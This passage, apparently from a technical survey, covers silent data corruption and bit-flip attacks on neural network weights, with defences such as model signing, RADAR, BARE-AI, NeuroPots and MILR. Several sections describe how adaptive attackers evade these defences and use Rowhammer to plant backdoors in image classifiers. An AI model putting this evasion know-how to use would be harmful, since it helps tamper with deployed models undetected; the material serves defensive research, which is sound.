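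Meta also looks for bad servers before they do damage. One program tests every machine in the fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Another runs short tests, lasting milliseconds to seconds, alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Engineers can also have many servers run the same short training job, with identical data and settings that make the results exactly repeatable. If one server produces different weights, its hardware is suspect. These tests can miss a fault that appears only with certain data or at a certain temperature.

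Most laboratory tests of damaged networks inject single-bit flips, which may be a poor model of faults in a processor's logic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated such faults in the circuits of a GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Others turned values into zero, infinity or "not a number".

Other researchers have used real faulty hardware. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy and unhealthy machines. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* used a similar comparison and found that the effect depended strongly on how stable the training was, so a fault that does little harm in one run may ruin another.

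### Repairing a training run

The usual repair during training is to replace the faulty machine and restart from the latest checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this process for a 65-billion-parameter language model trained on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare machines in addition to the 60 in use and swapped one in whenever hardware failed, which happened almost every week.

Restarting loses all the work since the last checkpoint. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a training step takes about 20 seconds and the GPUs save a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a failure can lose up to 33 minutes of work. The restart itself takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

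They therefore divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model and different training data. At the end of each step, the replicas add up their gradients, which are the weight changes computed from their data, and each applies the total. This keeps their weights identical, so if one replica fails, its replacement can copy the current weights from a healthy one.

The other replicas keep training in the meantime. If they are on step 100, the replacement loads the weights from the end of step 99 and contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the others' total gradient and applies it, so its weights match theirs. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues put useful training time at 80% of the total as a result.

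The exchange of gradients also spreads errors. If one GPU silently computes a wrong gradient, the error enters the total and changes the weights of every replica. The replicas remain identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and fetching weights from a healthy machine brings back the same damage. The only clean copy is a checkpoint from before the error. According to Meta, the effects of a corrupted gradient can take weeks or months to show, by which time many later checkpoints may contain the damage.

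Repeating some of the calculations can reveal such errors sooner. Meta describes a system in which extra machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, and training halts if their results differ from the originals. Google used exact replay to isolate wrong calculations when it trained Gemini. Both methods need training to be repeatable, because otherwise the results could differ even without an error.

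### Two copies and three

A model in service is easier to check because its weights should not change. Large services also run many replicas of the same model, which can be compared with each other.

If two copies differ, at least one is damaged, but the comparison does not show which. Checking both against a trusted hash can identify a good copy, which can then replace the bad one. With three copies, a majority vote can identify and repair the damaged one without a hash.

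Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. The probability that two or more of the three are corrupt is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about one in 3,400. Voting on whole copies fails in these cases. Voting on each bit separately usually still works if the damage is random, because two damaged copies seldom have the same bit wrong. In a model of 140 GB, which contains 1.12 trillion bits, two copies with 1,000 random flips each have less than a one-in-a-million chance of sharing one.

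Comparing replicas' answers is less reliable than comparing their weights. Two healthy replicas can disagree because language models often choose words partly at random. Even when the random choices are the same, small rounding differences can change an answer. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) points out that a wrong answer caused by hardware looks much like an ordinary mistake by the model.

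### Damage that copies share

The figure of 0.000298 depends on the copies failing independently, but a software bug or an attacker can damage all of them in the same way. If such shared damage accounts for 5% of corruptions, the chance that it happens between checks is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is already larger than 0.000298. Adding the remaining independent failures brings the total risk to about 0.00077.

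Extra copies hardly help with the shared part. Going from three copies to five would reduce the independent part from about 0.00027 to 0.00001, but the total would still be 0.00051. An operator would gain more by keeping the copies on different machines, with different software and separate access rights. The 1% and 5% are illustrations, and the real shares for models in service may be quite different.

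Three kinds of failure defeat replicas completely:

- **A damaged source file.** If the file was already wrong when the servers loaded it, all the copies agree and match any hash computed from it.
- **A false reference hash.** An attacker who can change both the weights and the trusted value can make the damage pass the check. They can also change only the trusted value, so that healthy servers fail the check and go out of service.
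- **A faulty processor.** If the weights are correct but the processor multiplies them wrongly, their hash still matches, and reloading them changes nothing.

Solving the last problem requires checking the arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a prototype, SProbe, that checks the results of integer matrix multiplications. It locates a wrong result by layer, row and column and calculates the size of the error, so software can correct the result or recompute it. It also records each GPU's faults, so an operator can compare a GPU with the rest of the fleet and withdraw it if it is getting worse. Because integer arithmetic is exact, SProbe doesn't have to allow for rounding, but a fault in the checking code could still cause a false alarm.

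Most of the fault rates above come from training or scientific computing, so they are weak evidence of how often users receive answers from a damaged model. Meta discusses serving separately and warns that one fault can affect thousands of users, but it gives no rate. Faults could go unnoticed for longer in serving than in training, because a service usually has no correct answers to compare with, while a training team can watch for sudden jumps in the model's error on its training data. One of Meta's methods is to record the normal range of each neuron's output and look for departures from it. This takes a lot of computation, so a large service would apply it to only a sample of requests.

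### Signed model files

The team that runs a model is often not the team that trained it, so it needs a way to check that the file it received is genuine. A hash published beside the file does not help if an attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer computes it from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed file.

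Google (2025) recommends signing models because people cannot find tampering by inspecting the weights. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing tool it had developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool works with models of any size and format.

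According to OpenSSF, the tool lists all the model's files with their hashes and signs the whole list. The list can include settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a language model reads. Including the tokenizer matters because changing it can ruin a model's output without altering any weights. Signing the files together also prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different versions, which would each pass if signed separately.

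A valid signature is useful only if it comes from the right signer, so in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies the expected signer when running the verification command. The check also cannot show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them. If a faulty GPU corrupted the model during training, the corrupted weights will still pass verification.

A signature covers only the stored file, but a bit can flip as soon as the weights are in memory. An operator can verify the signature, load the file, and immediately compute reference hashes of the loaded weights. The operator can then use those hashes to detect later changes, as long as nobody who could tamper with the server can access them.

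## RADAR and BARE-AI: resetting suspect weights without recovering their values

A hash can show that a block of weights has changed, but restoring the exact values requires a clean copy. A small device may not have room for one, and a driver-assistance system may not have time to load it. Some methods therefore aim only for functional repair, replacing suspect weights with a harmless value such as zero or the layer's average. This especially suits deliberate bit flips, because attackers tend to turn small weights into large ones.

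### RADAR's two-bit signature

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed an early method of this kind for image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They first studied the damage using an attack published by Rakin and colleagues in 2019, which searches for the most harmful bits to flip. They ran it 100 times on each of two networks, with ten flips each time. On ResNet-20, a small network that sorts images into ten categories, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight. On the larger ResNet-18, 913 of the 1,000 did. In both networks, more than four-fifths of the targeted weights had values between −32 and 32.

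RADAR is therefore designed mainly to detect flips in the top bit. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and computes two bits from it:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The two bits form the group's signature. The device computes all the signatures while the weights are intact and stores them in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume an attacker cannot alter. Whenever the device fetches weights from main memory for an inference, it recomputes their signatures and compares them with the stored ones.

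A group with the weights 5, −12, 20 and 3 has M = 16. Both 16/256 and 16/128 round down to 0, so the signature is 00. If the top bit of the 5 flips, the weight becomes −123 and M falls to −112. Both −112/256 and −112/128 then round down to −1, which is odd, so the signature changes to 11 and RADAR flags the group.

A flip in a top bit raises or lowers M by 128, so a single flip always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions leave M unchanged. For example, if the top bit of −12 flips as well, that weight becomes 116 and M returns to 16. The signature is then 00 again, although two of the four weights are each off by 128.

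RADAR makes such pairs harder to arrange by masking the weights. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights RADAR subtracts instead of adding. Suppose it subtracts the −12 and adds the others. The intact group then sums to 40 and has the signature 00. After both flips, the sum is −123 − 116 + 20 + 3 = −216, the signature is 10, and RADAR flags the group. If the key had given both flipped weights the same sign, the errors would still have cancelled. An attacker who does not know the key therefore has about an even chance of hiding any two top-bit flips in the same group.

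The other protection is interleaving, which builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer. One group might contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can be secret too, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group. Interleaving also helps when the attacker is not trying to evade detection, because the most harmful flips sometimes lie close together and could otherwise fall in the same group.

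On ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of ten flips on average, and it does not repair the flips it misses. It is much less likely to miss an entire attack, because flagging one group is enough to detect it. Li and colleagues simulated ten random top-bit flips among 512 weights in groups of 32, and all ten escaped detection about once in 100,000 trials.

### Setting a damaged group to zero

A signature shows which group is damaged but not which weight, so RADAR sets the whole group to zero. In the example, this replaces one error of 128 with errors of 5, 12, 20 and 3. Small errors in separate weights partly cancel out in the layer's output, so the sum of their squares is a better guide to the harm than the sum of the errors themselves. The squares of the four errors add up to 578, compared with 16,384 for the original error.

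Larger groups lose more healthy weights. With 128 weights in a group, the squares add up to less than 16,384 only if the typical weight is smaller than about 11. With 512 weights, the limit is about 6. Accuracy does not follow this rule exactly, but it also falls as groups get larger. In Li and colleagues' tests, ten flips lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%, and RADAR then raised it to the following levels:

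| Weights per group | Accuracy without interleaving | Accuracy with interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62.69% | 66.33% |
| 256 | 59.95% | 64.96% |
| 512 | 57.46% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract claims a recovery to above 69%, which these results do not support. ResNet-20 was harder to repair. Ten flips reduced its accuracy from 90.15% to 18.01%, and RADAR restored it to only 81.07%, even with groups of eight weights.

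For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 KB. In a simulation of a small eight-core processor, RADAR made inference 0.58% slower, or 1.83% with interleaving. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, needed 36.4 KB and about five times as much extra time. The best accuracy requires groups of 128, which need four times as many signatures, or about 22 KB. A language model with 70 billion weights would need about 34 MB of signatures even with groups of 512, which is a lot to keep in protected memory on a chip.

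Zeroing a damaged weight occasionally restores it exactly, because some weights were already zero before the attack. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, makes this more likely by first pruning the network, which means setting many of its weights to zero. Pruning helps because attackers often choose weights that are zero or close to it. Crossfire also uses hashes to locate the damage more precisely than RADAR, so it can spare more healthy weights.

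### BARE-AI's activation statistics

RADAR checks the weights themselves. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose watching the activations instead, on the principle that a damaged layer produces unusual outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Counters on the chip record statistics for each layer's activations, such as their average, their spread and the share close to zero.
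2. A detector, trained on examples from intact and damaged networks, decides whether the statistics indicate an attack.
3. If they do, the system calculates an activation shift index for each layer. This is the average relative change in the layer's statistics, so changes of 20% in one and 40% in another give 0.3. The system flags layers whose index has risen far more than the rest.
4. In the flagged layers, it resets outlying weights to the layer's normal average.

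The last step uses the z-score, z = (w − μ)/σ, where w is the weight and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights before the damage. Suppose μ is 0.001, σ is 0.02, and the system resets any weight with a z-score above 3 or below −3 to μ. If a bit flip has turned 0.005 into −0.123, the z-score is −6.2 and the weight becomes 0.001, which is 0.004 below its original value. The repair itself needs only two stored numbers per layer, μ and σ, and does not change most healthy weights.

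The z-score cannot reveal a wrong weight within the normal range. With a scale factor of 0.001, a weight of 0.005 is stored as the integer 5, and flipping its third-highest bit gives 37, or 0.037. The z-score is only 1.8, so the wrong value stays. Limiting the activations has a similar weakness. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that flips bits in biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The researchers capped each layer's activations at the largest value seen on a sample of training data, but this did not reduce the attack's success on any of six image classifiers. Integer networks already limit their activations, and a flipped bias can hold an output at the limit for every input.

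Flipped signs in floating-point weights are also hard to repair. Rahaman and colleagues describe large weights with flipped signs as exactly the kind of outlier their filter should catch. But the average weight in a layer is usually close to zero, and changing 0.05 to −0.05 hardly affects its distance from zero. A cut-off strict enough to catch −0.05 would also reset healthy weights of that size. This may explain a weak result in their tests. After 100 sign flips in large weights, a ResNet-18 that had scored 93.1% was down to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%. (Another table in the paper lists a recovery figure of 94.1% for what looks like the same attack. Since this is higher than the undamaged network's accuracy, it probably measures something else.)

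The method did much better against other attacks on image classifiers. It did poorly on language models, which are the last three in this table:

| Model | Bits flipped | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |
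| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues tested Llama on MMLU and SST-2, where guessing would score 25% and 50%. The repaired model scored 27%, which is too low for practical use. They attribute this to the depth of language models, which lets errors build up from layer to layer, and to the use of an average where a precise value is needed. The comparison with image classifiers is also uneven, because the language models had at least five times as many flipped bits as the classifiers in the table.

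Detection worked better than repair. The detector recognised up to 98% of attacks on image classifiers and 74% to 95% of those on language models. In floating-point weights, it recognised 95% to 98% of attacks on exponent bits but only 70% to 75% of attacks on mantissa bits, which do less harm.

These rates may not carry over to a working chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured them with three large classifiers running in software, but the chip design uses a neural network with only 28 neurons. They trained this small network to imitate the large classifiers but did not report how well it detects attacks. One of the most informative statistics was the monitored network's loss, which measures its error. Calculating the loss normally requires the correct answers, which a system in service rarely has.

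False alarms are another problem. In tests with one to eight random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, a server that handled ten requests a second and checked each one would have a false alarm about every three seconds. Each false alarm could trigger a repair that resets healthy weights.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the hardware would use less than 3% more energy and less than 4% more chip area, and would make inference about 10% slower. With only 20 counters, the slowdown would fall to 6.3%, with a detection rate of 93.6%. The added circuits exist only as a design, and the energy and area figures compare them with an older chip, scaled to modern dimensions. Rahaman and colleagues say the design has an advantage over error-correcting codes because its overhead does not depend on how many bits an attacker flips. This is true of detection,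 but repair gets worse as the damage grows. ResNet-18 recovered to 58.4% after 50 sign flips, but only to 46.9% after 100.

The detector and its reference data must stay intact. They are stored on the processor chip, in a type of memory that Rowhammer does not affect. They take only a few kilobytes, so protecting them with an error-correcting code would add little overhead. An attacker who controlled the chip's firmware could still change the settings or switch the counters off.

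### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker can evade RADAR by flipping bits below the top one. If the second-highest bit of the 5 in the earlier example flips, the weight becomes 69 and M rises from 16 to 80, but the signature is still 00. Such an attack needs more flips. *SANAI* (2026), a study of error correction for network weights, found that the damage from a flip shrinks geometrically from the top bit down, and Li and colleagues needed about 30 flips in the second-highest bits of ResNet-20 to do as much harm as ten in the top bits.

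They suggest adding a third bit to the signature, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, to catch these flips. The attacker could then flip the next lower bit instead. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, estimate that extending RADAR to all eight bits would make ResNet-20 about 40% slower. They also argue that an attacker could plant a backdoor without changing the top bits, though they did not test this against RADAR.

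Tol and colleagues tested Weight Reconstruction, an earlier repair method from the group that developed RADAR. When a weight changes, the method spreads the effect of the change over other weights so that no single error dominates. This limits the damage but doesn't recover the lost value.

The test used ResNet-32, another small classifier with ten categories, and a backdoor meant to make the network assign any image with a certain pattern to a category the attacker chose. Without a defence, 95 bit flips sent 91.46% of the images with the pattern to that category, while accuracy on ordinary images was 91.77%. Weight Reconstruction reduced the same attack's success rate to 32.89%.

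Tol and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew about the defence, and searched the defended network for harmful flips. The attack's success rate rose to 94.04%, slightly higher than with no defence. Weight Reconstruction follows a fixed procedure, so an attacker can account for its effect when choosing the flips. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 89.51%, so a routine test might not have revealed the backdoor.

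Tol and colleagues also showed that such backdoors are possible in physical memory. They used Rowhammer to flip ten bits in a ResNet-20 and reached a success rate of 92%. To account for the limits of real memory, their search chose at most one bit in each 4 KB page.

Rahaman and colleagues tested BARE-AI against attackers who knew which statistics the counters record and chose flips and inputs to disturb those statistics as little as possible. The detector still caught 94.3% of the attacks on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only two image classifiers and did not measure repair or show how much harm the undetected attacks did. An attacker could also try to keep every damaged weight within the normal range. The system might then detect the attack but have no outliers to reset.

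Another defence, *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), uses decoys to influence which weights an attacker chooses. It selects a few neurons at random, multiplies their outputs by a factor such as 2, and divides the weights applied to those outputs by the same factor. An output of 3 and a weight of 10 become 6 and 5, so their product is still 30. But a bit flip that changes the weight by 128 now changes the result by 768 instead of 384. An attacker looking for the most harmful bits is therefore likely to choose these "honey weights", which the system checks with checksums and restores from a small clean copy in protected memory.

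NeuroPots can thus repair the honey weights exactly while storing far less than a full copy. For ResNet-34, the extra data came to 99 KB, or 0.5% of the model's size, and inference took 5.1% longer. The decoys also lowered the network's accuracy from 72.56% to 71.05% before any attack.

Across six networks, the checksums detected every attack. Liu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it brought accuracy to within three percentage points of the original. Repairs succeeded in about 90% of cases against the 2019 attack, and in 75% to 82% against attackers who knew of the decoys but not where they were. Repair often succeeded even when some flips missed the decoys. In one attack on VGG-16, ten of the 13 flips hit honey weights, and restoring those ten raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%.

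An attacker who knows the exact positions of the honey weights can avoid them. Liu and colleagues responded by adding more decoys and making other sensitive neurons less attractive targets. In ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to 243, but they do not claim that NeuroPots could repair the damage afterwards. NeuroPots would also be little help with accidental faults. In ResNet-34, honey weights make up only about 0.5% of the total, so a random flip would almost always miss them.

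## MILR and real-number codes: solving for lost weights

RADAR and BARE-AI do not recover the original values of the damaged weights. A repair program can sometimes calculate those values if it still has equations that the weights satisfied before the damage. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020), short for "mathematically induced layer recovery", gets these equations from the layer's own arithmetic by storing some of the layer's outputs. Ponader, Thomas and colleagues (2021) later published a peer-reviewed version. A more recent method adjusts the weights so that they satisfy equations chosen in advance.

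### How MILR recovers a layer

A layer computes Y = XW, so its input and output together can reveal its weights. Suppose a neuron has two weights, a and b, and both are lost. A record made before the damage shows that the input (1, 1) gave 7 and the input (1, 2) gave 11:

a + b = 7

a + 2b = 11

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 4, so a = 3. The damaged values don't appear in the calculation, so it doesn't matter how wrong they were. But each unknown weight needs an equation, so a neuron with 6,400 unknown weights needs 6,400 equations.

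MILR works in three phases:

1. **Setup.** When the network first starts on a machine, MILR feeds random numbers into its layers and stores some of the outputs. It doesn't need to store the inputs, because a random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.
2. **Detection.** At intervals, MILR regenerates the inputs, runs each layer and compares the results with a "partial checkpoint". This holds one output for each set of weights that the layer uses repeatedly. In a convolution layer, for example, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and gives one output at each position. A single one of these can reveal a change in the filter.
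3. **Recovery.** For a damaged layer, MILR obtains a complete input and output from "full checkpoints", solves the equations and overwrites the weights.

A checkpoint here is a stored input or output of a layer, not a saved state of a training run. For convolution layers, a partial checkpoint can be up to a hundred times smaller than a full one.

To save space, MILR doesn't store full checkpoints that it can calculate from others. Suppose it has stored the inputs of layers f and h, but not of g, the layer between them. If g is damaged, MILR runs f forward to get g's input. If f is damaged, MILR starts from h's input, which is also g's output, and runs g backward to get f's output.

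Running a layer backward means solving for its inputs, so the layer needs at least as many outputs as inputs. If it has too few, MILR adds random weights used only for recovery and stores the outputs they produce, or stores a checkpoint if that takes less space. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping, say, only the largest value in each patch, always need a checkpoint because they discard the other values. ReLU, a common activation function, also discards information by turning negative numbers into zero. MILR skips it during recovery because the stored values only have to be consistent with each other, not with the network's behavior on real images.

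The method fails if both f and g are damaged, because running g backward would use wrong weights and give wrong values for f. MILR can therefore repair only one damaged layer between two neighbouring checkpoints, though it can in principle recover every weight in that layer.

Many convolution layers are an exception, because their filters have more weights than output positions. One layer in the tests had 288 weights per filter but only 100 output positions, which gave 100 equations for 288 unknown weights. For these layers, MILR also stores short check codes for groups of four weights, along both the rows and the columns of the weight table. A wrong weight causes a mismatch in one row code and one column code, and the point where they cross gives its position. MILR then treats only the flagged weights as unknown, so in the example layer it can solve for up to 100 of them per filter.

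### One flipped bit in encrypted memory

Ponader and colleagues designed MILR for cloud machines that encrypt their memory so that other customers and the operator cannot read it. Some of these machines use AES-XTS, which encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits. Flipping one bit of an encrypted block changes about half the bits of the decrypted block.

A 128-bit block holds four float32 weights, and after such a flip all four are effectively random bit patterns. Half of all float32 bit patterns have a top exponent bit of 1, which means a magnitude of at least 2. There is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the four weights is this large, and that weight may well be many orders of magnitude larger.

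Error-correcting memory works on the encrypted data, so it normally corrects a single flipped bit before decryption. But if an error gets past it, or the machine has no such memory, a SECDED code on the decrypted weights is useless, because each affected 32-bit weight has about 16 wrong bits. Counter-mode encryption, which *SeDA* (2025) describes for neural-network chips, avoids this problem. The hardware combines each bit of data with one bit of a secret pad, so a flipped bit in the encrypted data changes only one bit of the decrypted weight.

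### How MILR performed

Ponader and colleagues tested MILR on three small image classifiers with float32 weights. One had 1.7 million weights and recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. The other two, with 0.7 million and 2.4 million weights, sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 84.8% and 83.6% accuracy. The results below are percentages of each network's original accuracy.

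The first experiment flipped random bits. At a rate of one flip in ten million bits, the digit network had about five flips and usually kept 99.1% of its accuracy, though it could drop to 64.5%. An ordinary SECDED code protected the network up to about one flip in 100,000 bits. With MILR, it kept 99% of its accuracy up to one flip in 10,000 bits, apart from an outlier.

On the smaller colour network, both methods restored full accuracy up to one flip in 100,000 bits. At five flips in 10,000 bits, MILR restored 80.2% of the original accuracy and SECDED 16.9%, while the two together restored 100%. At that rate, about 11,000 of the network's weights contain at least one wrong bit, but only about 86 contain two or more. SECDED corrects the single errors, which leaves MILR with far fewer weights to solve for.

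Ordinary memory is unlikely to reach such rates by accident. Ponader and colleagues assume a worst case of 75,000 errors per megabit per billion hours. At that rate, the digit network would have one error about every ten days, and it would take about 150 years for one in every 10,000 bits to be wrong. For random flips in ordinary memory, SECDED with regular scrubbing should be enough. MILR is more useful when errors come in bursts, when encryption multiplies them, or when the memory itself is much less reliable.

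The second experiment flipped all 32 bits of randomly chosen weights, which SECDED cannot correct. MILR kept the digit network's accuracy at 99.9% up to a rate of five in 10,000, or about 830 wrong weights. The paper's conclusion gives the limit as one in 1,000, twice the figure in its results. On the smaller colour network, accuracy started to fall above one in 10,000, as errors damaged more than one layer between the same two checkpoints.

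Flipping every bit of a weight only approximates the errors in encrypted memory. A flip turns 0.01 into about −440, whereas a decryption error produces a random bit pattern, whose value can be as large as 10³⁸. The experiment also scattered the wrong weights at random, while a decryption error damages four neighbouring weights at once. The size of the errors should matter little where MILR locates them, since it solves for the weights without using the damaged values.

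In the third experiment, Ponader and colleagues overwrote one layer at a time with random numbers. They counted biases as separate layers, and MILR restored all 22 of these to full accuracy. It restored only eight of the 22 layers that hold the other weights. The remaining 14 were convolution layers with too few equations to solve for their weights.

MILR found every damaged layer in only 78.6% of tests on the digit network and 64.7% on the smaller colour network. The misses did little harm on the digit network, which still recovered to 99.9%, because a change that barely affects the stored output usually barely affects the network's answers. But an attacker who knew the seed could exploit this. For example, if the test input is (1, 2), raising a by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Ponader and colleagues did not test such an attack.

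Checking a whole network took 10 to 18 milliseconds on a desktop computer, about as long as classifying one image on its own. A check took 200 to 300 times as long as classifying one image in a large batch, because batching greatly reduces the time per image. Recovery time rose faster than the number of errors, because larger sets of equations take disproportionately longer to solve.

The repaired weights also differ slightly from the originals. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, and solving equations can magnify the rounding errors. With inputs of (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), the neuron above would give outputs of 7 and 7.004. If rounding turned the second output into 7.005, the solution would be 2 and 5 instead of 3 and 4. Random inputs are rarely so similar, but errors can grow more in a layer with thousands of unknowns. A restored layer can therefore classify perfectly and still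 fail a hash check. *LM-Fix* (2025), which applies the same idea to language models, avoids the problem by treating the stored bits as integers.

### When the equations take as much room as a copy

A fully connected layer with N inputs and P outputs has N × P weights. To solve for all of them, MILR needs N test inputs with P outputs each. That makes N × P output values, as many numbers as a copy of the weights would contain.

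The table compares MILR's stored data with a copy of each network. The last column shows the calculated space that the outputs for the largest fully connected layer would take.

| Network | Copy of all weights | MILR's stored data | Outputs for the largest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6.68 MB | 6.81 MB | 6.55 MB |
| Colour, smaller | 2.79 MB | 1.51 MB | 1.05 MB |
| Colour, larger | 9.56 MB | 8.50 MB | 6.29 MB |

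For the digit network, MILR takes more space than a copy of the weights, because one fully connected layer contains 98% of them. The colour networks have more of their weights in convolution layers, where MILR saves space by not keeping enough data to restore a whole layer.

A copy would restore any number of damaged layers bit for bit. Adding a 32-byte hash would allow it to detect errors, which Ponader and colleagues point out a copy alone cannot do. The copy could also be kept on disk, where they suggest storing the checkpoints because space is cheap. Saving about 1 MB on each colour network is a weak reason to accept slower and less complete repair.

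### Building equations into the weights

The equations take much less room if the weights themselves satisfy a simple rule. Li, Cho and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RADAR, developed such a code in *Repair Brain Damage*. They call it a real-number code because it works with the weights' numerical values, whereas Hamming's code works with bits. It adds no parameters to the network. *SANAI* also avoids extra memory, but by hiding binary check bits in less sensitive weights.

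Take the four weights (1, −2, 1, 0). Their sum is zero, and so is the sum of each weight multiplied by its position:

1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0

If the third weight changes to 6, the plain sum becomes 5 and the position-weighted sum becomes 15. An error changes the plain sum by its own size and the weighted sum by its size times its position. So the error is 5, its position is 15/5 = 3, and subtracting 5 from the third weight restores its original value of 1. *FT-Transformer* (2025) uses the same ratio to locate errors in a language model's calculations.

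Two equations are not enough to correct two errors. If the second and fourth weights each rise by 2, the weights become (1, 0, 1, 2) and the sums become 4 and 12. These sums match an error of 4 in position 3, and subtracting it gives (1, 0, −3, 2). Both sums are now zero, but three weights are wrong. In general, a code needs at least two equations for each error it corrects.

When there are many errors, trying every combination of positions would take far too long. Li and colleagues instead look for the set of changes with the smallest total size that makes all the equations hold again. This is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The method does not work with every set of equations. In the first example, errors of 2.5 in positions 2 and 4 would also give sums of 5 and 15. Their total size would also be 5, so total size would not distinguish the two explanations.

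Random equations work much better. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, proved that with enough of them, the smallest total identifies the true errors exactly, whatever their size, if only a small share of the values is wrong. With half as many equations as values, their proof covers about one wrong value in 4,300. In their experiments, the method worked with up to about 17% of the values wrong. Li and colleagues rely on this theory when they say that their code can correct more errors in larger layers.

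### Constraining a trained network

Ordinary training doesn't produce weights that satisfy such equations, so Li and colleagues use projection, which replaces the weights with the nearest set that satisfies them. If the weights must add up to zero, projection subtracts their average from each one. For example, the weights (1.1, −2.0, 1.2, 0.1) have an average of 0.1 and become (1.0, −2.1, 1.1, 0.0). Projection can be done during or after training. Li and colleagues trained their digit classifier normally for 100 passes through the data and then projected its weights.

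They also add equations that reveal errors during normal use. In the simplest version, the last neuron's weights are the negative sum of the other neurons' weights. The layer's outputs, before any biases are added, then sum to zero for every input. If they don't, either a weight or the calculation is wrong. This test adds little work because it needs only the outputs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* warns that conventional checksums require extra memory access, and memory access already limits the speed of language models.

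Like RADAR's sums, this test misses errors that cancel, such as +5 and −5 in weights that multiply the same input. Li and colleagues' procedure looks for wrong weights only when the outputs don't add up to zero, so it would not look for these. Checking the random equations at regular intervals would catch such pairs. To satisfy 500 equations, an attacker would normally have to change more than 500 weights, far more than the few flips that most attacks use.

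### How many errors the code corrected

In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues protected the first layer of a three-layer network, whose 200,704 weights made up most of the network's parameters. They added errors, typically about 2 in size, to randomly chosen weights, and two small errors to the layer's output. With up to 210 wrong weights, about 0.1% of the layer's total, the repaired network stayed close to the ordinary network's 96.41% accuracy. They tested up to 420 errors, with ten trials at each level.

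Li and colleagues say that in this experiment they divided the layer into 56 groups to simplify the calculation and put 5 to 30 errors in each. That would make 280 to 1,680 errors in total, but they report 70 to 420, which fits 14 groups, so it is unclear how many equations there were for each weight.

A test on random numbers gives a better idea of how many equations repair requires. With 100 errors in a table of 39,800 values, reliable repair took about 800 random equations, or eight per error, compared with the theoretical minimum of two.

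Li and colleagues also protected the output layer of a larger network with 22 convolution layers, which sorted colour photographs with 93.18% accuracy. Its accuracy remained stable with up to 210 errors (about 4%) among the output layer's 5,120 weights. The code covered only that layer, a tiny part of the network. It used 1,012 equations, about one for every five weights, and that ratio might reduce accuracy more in other layers.

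Li and colleagues find it surprising that the output layer could satisfy the zero-sum rule without losing accuracy. It can because the network chooses the category with the highest output, and subtracting the average of the ten neurons' weights from each shifts all ten outputs by the same amount, so the highest stays the highest. The same reasoning doesn't apply to hidden layers, so the output layer's result is little evidence that they could also satisfy the rule without losing accuracy.

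### Rounding and very large errors

The equations hold exactly only for weights of unlimited precision. Stored weights are rounded, so the sums differ slightly from zero even in an undamaged layer, and the repair program has to tolerate these small differences. Li and colleagues did not test the code on weights stored in few bits.

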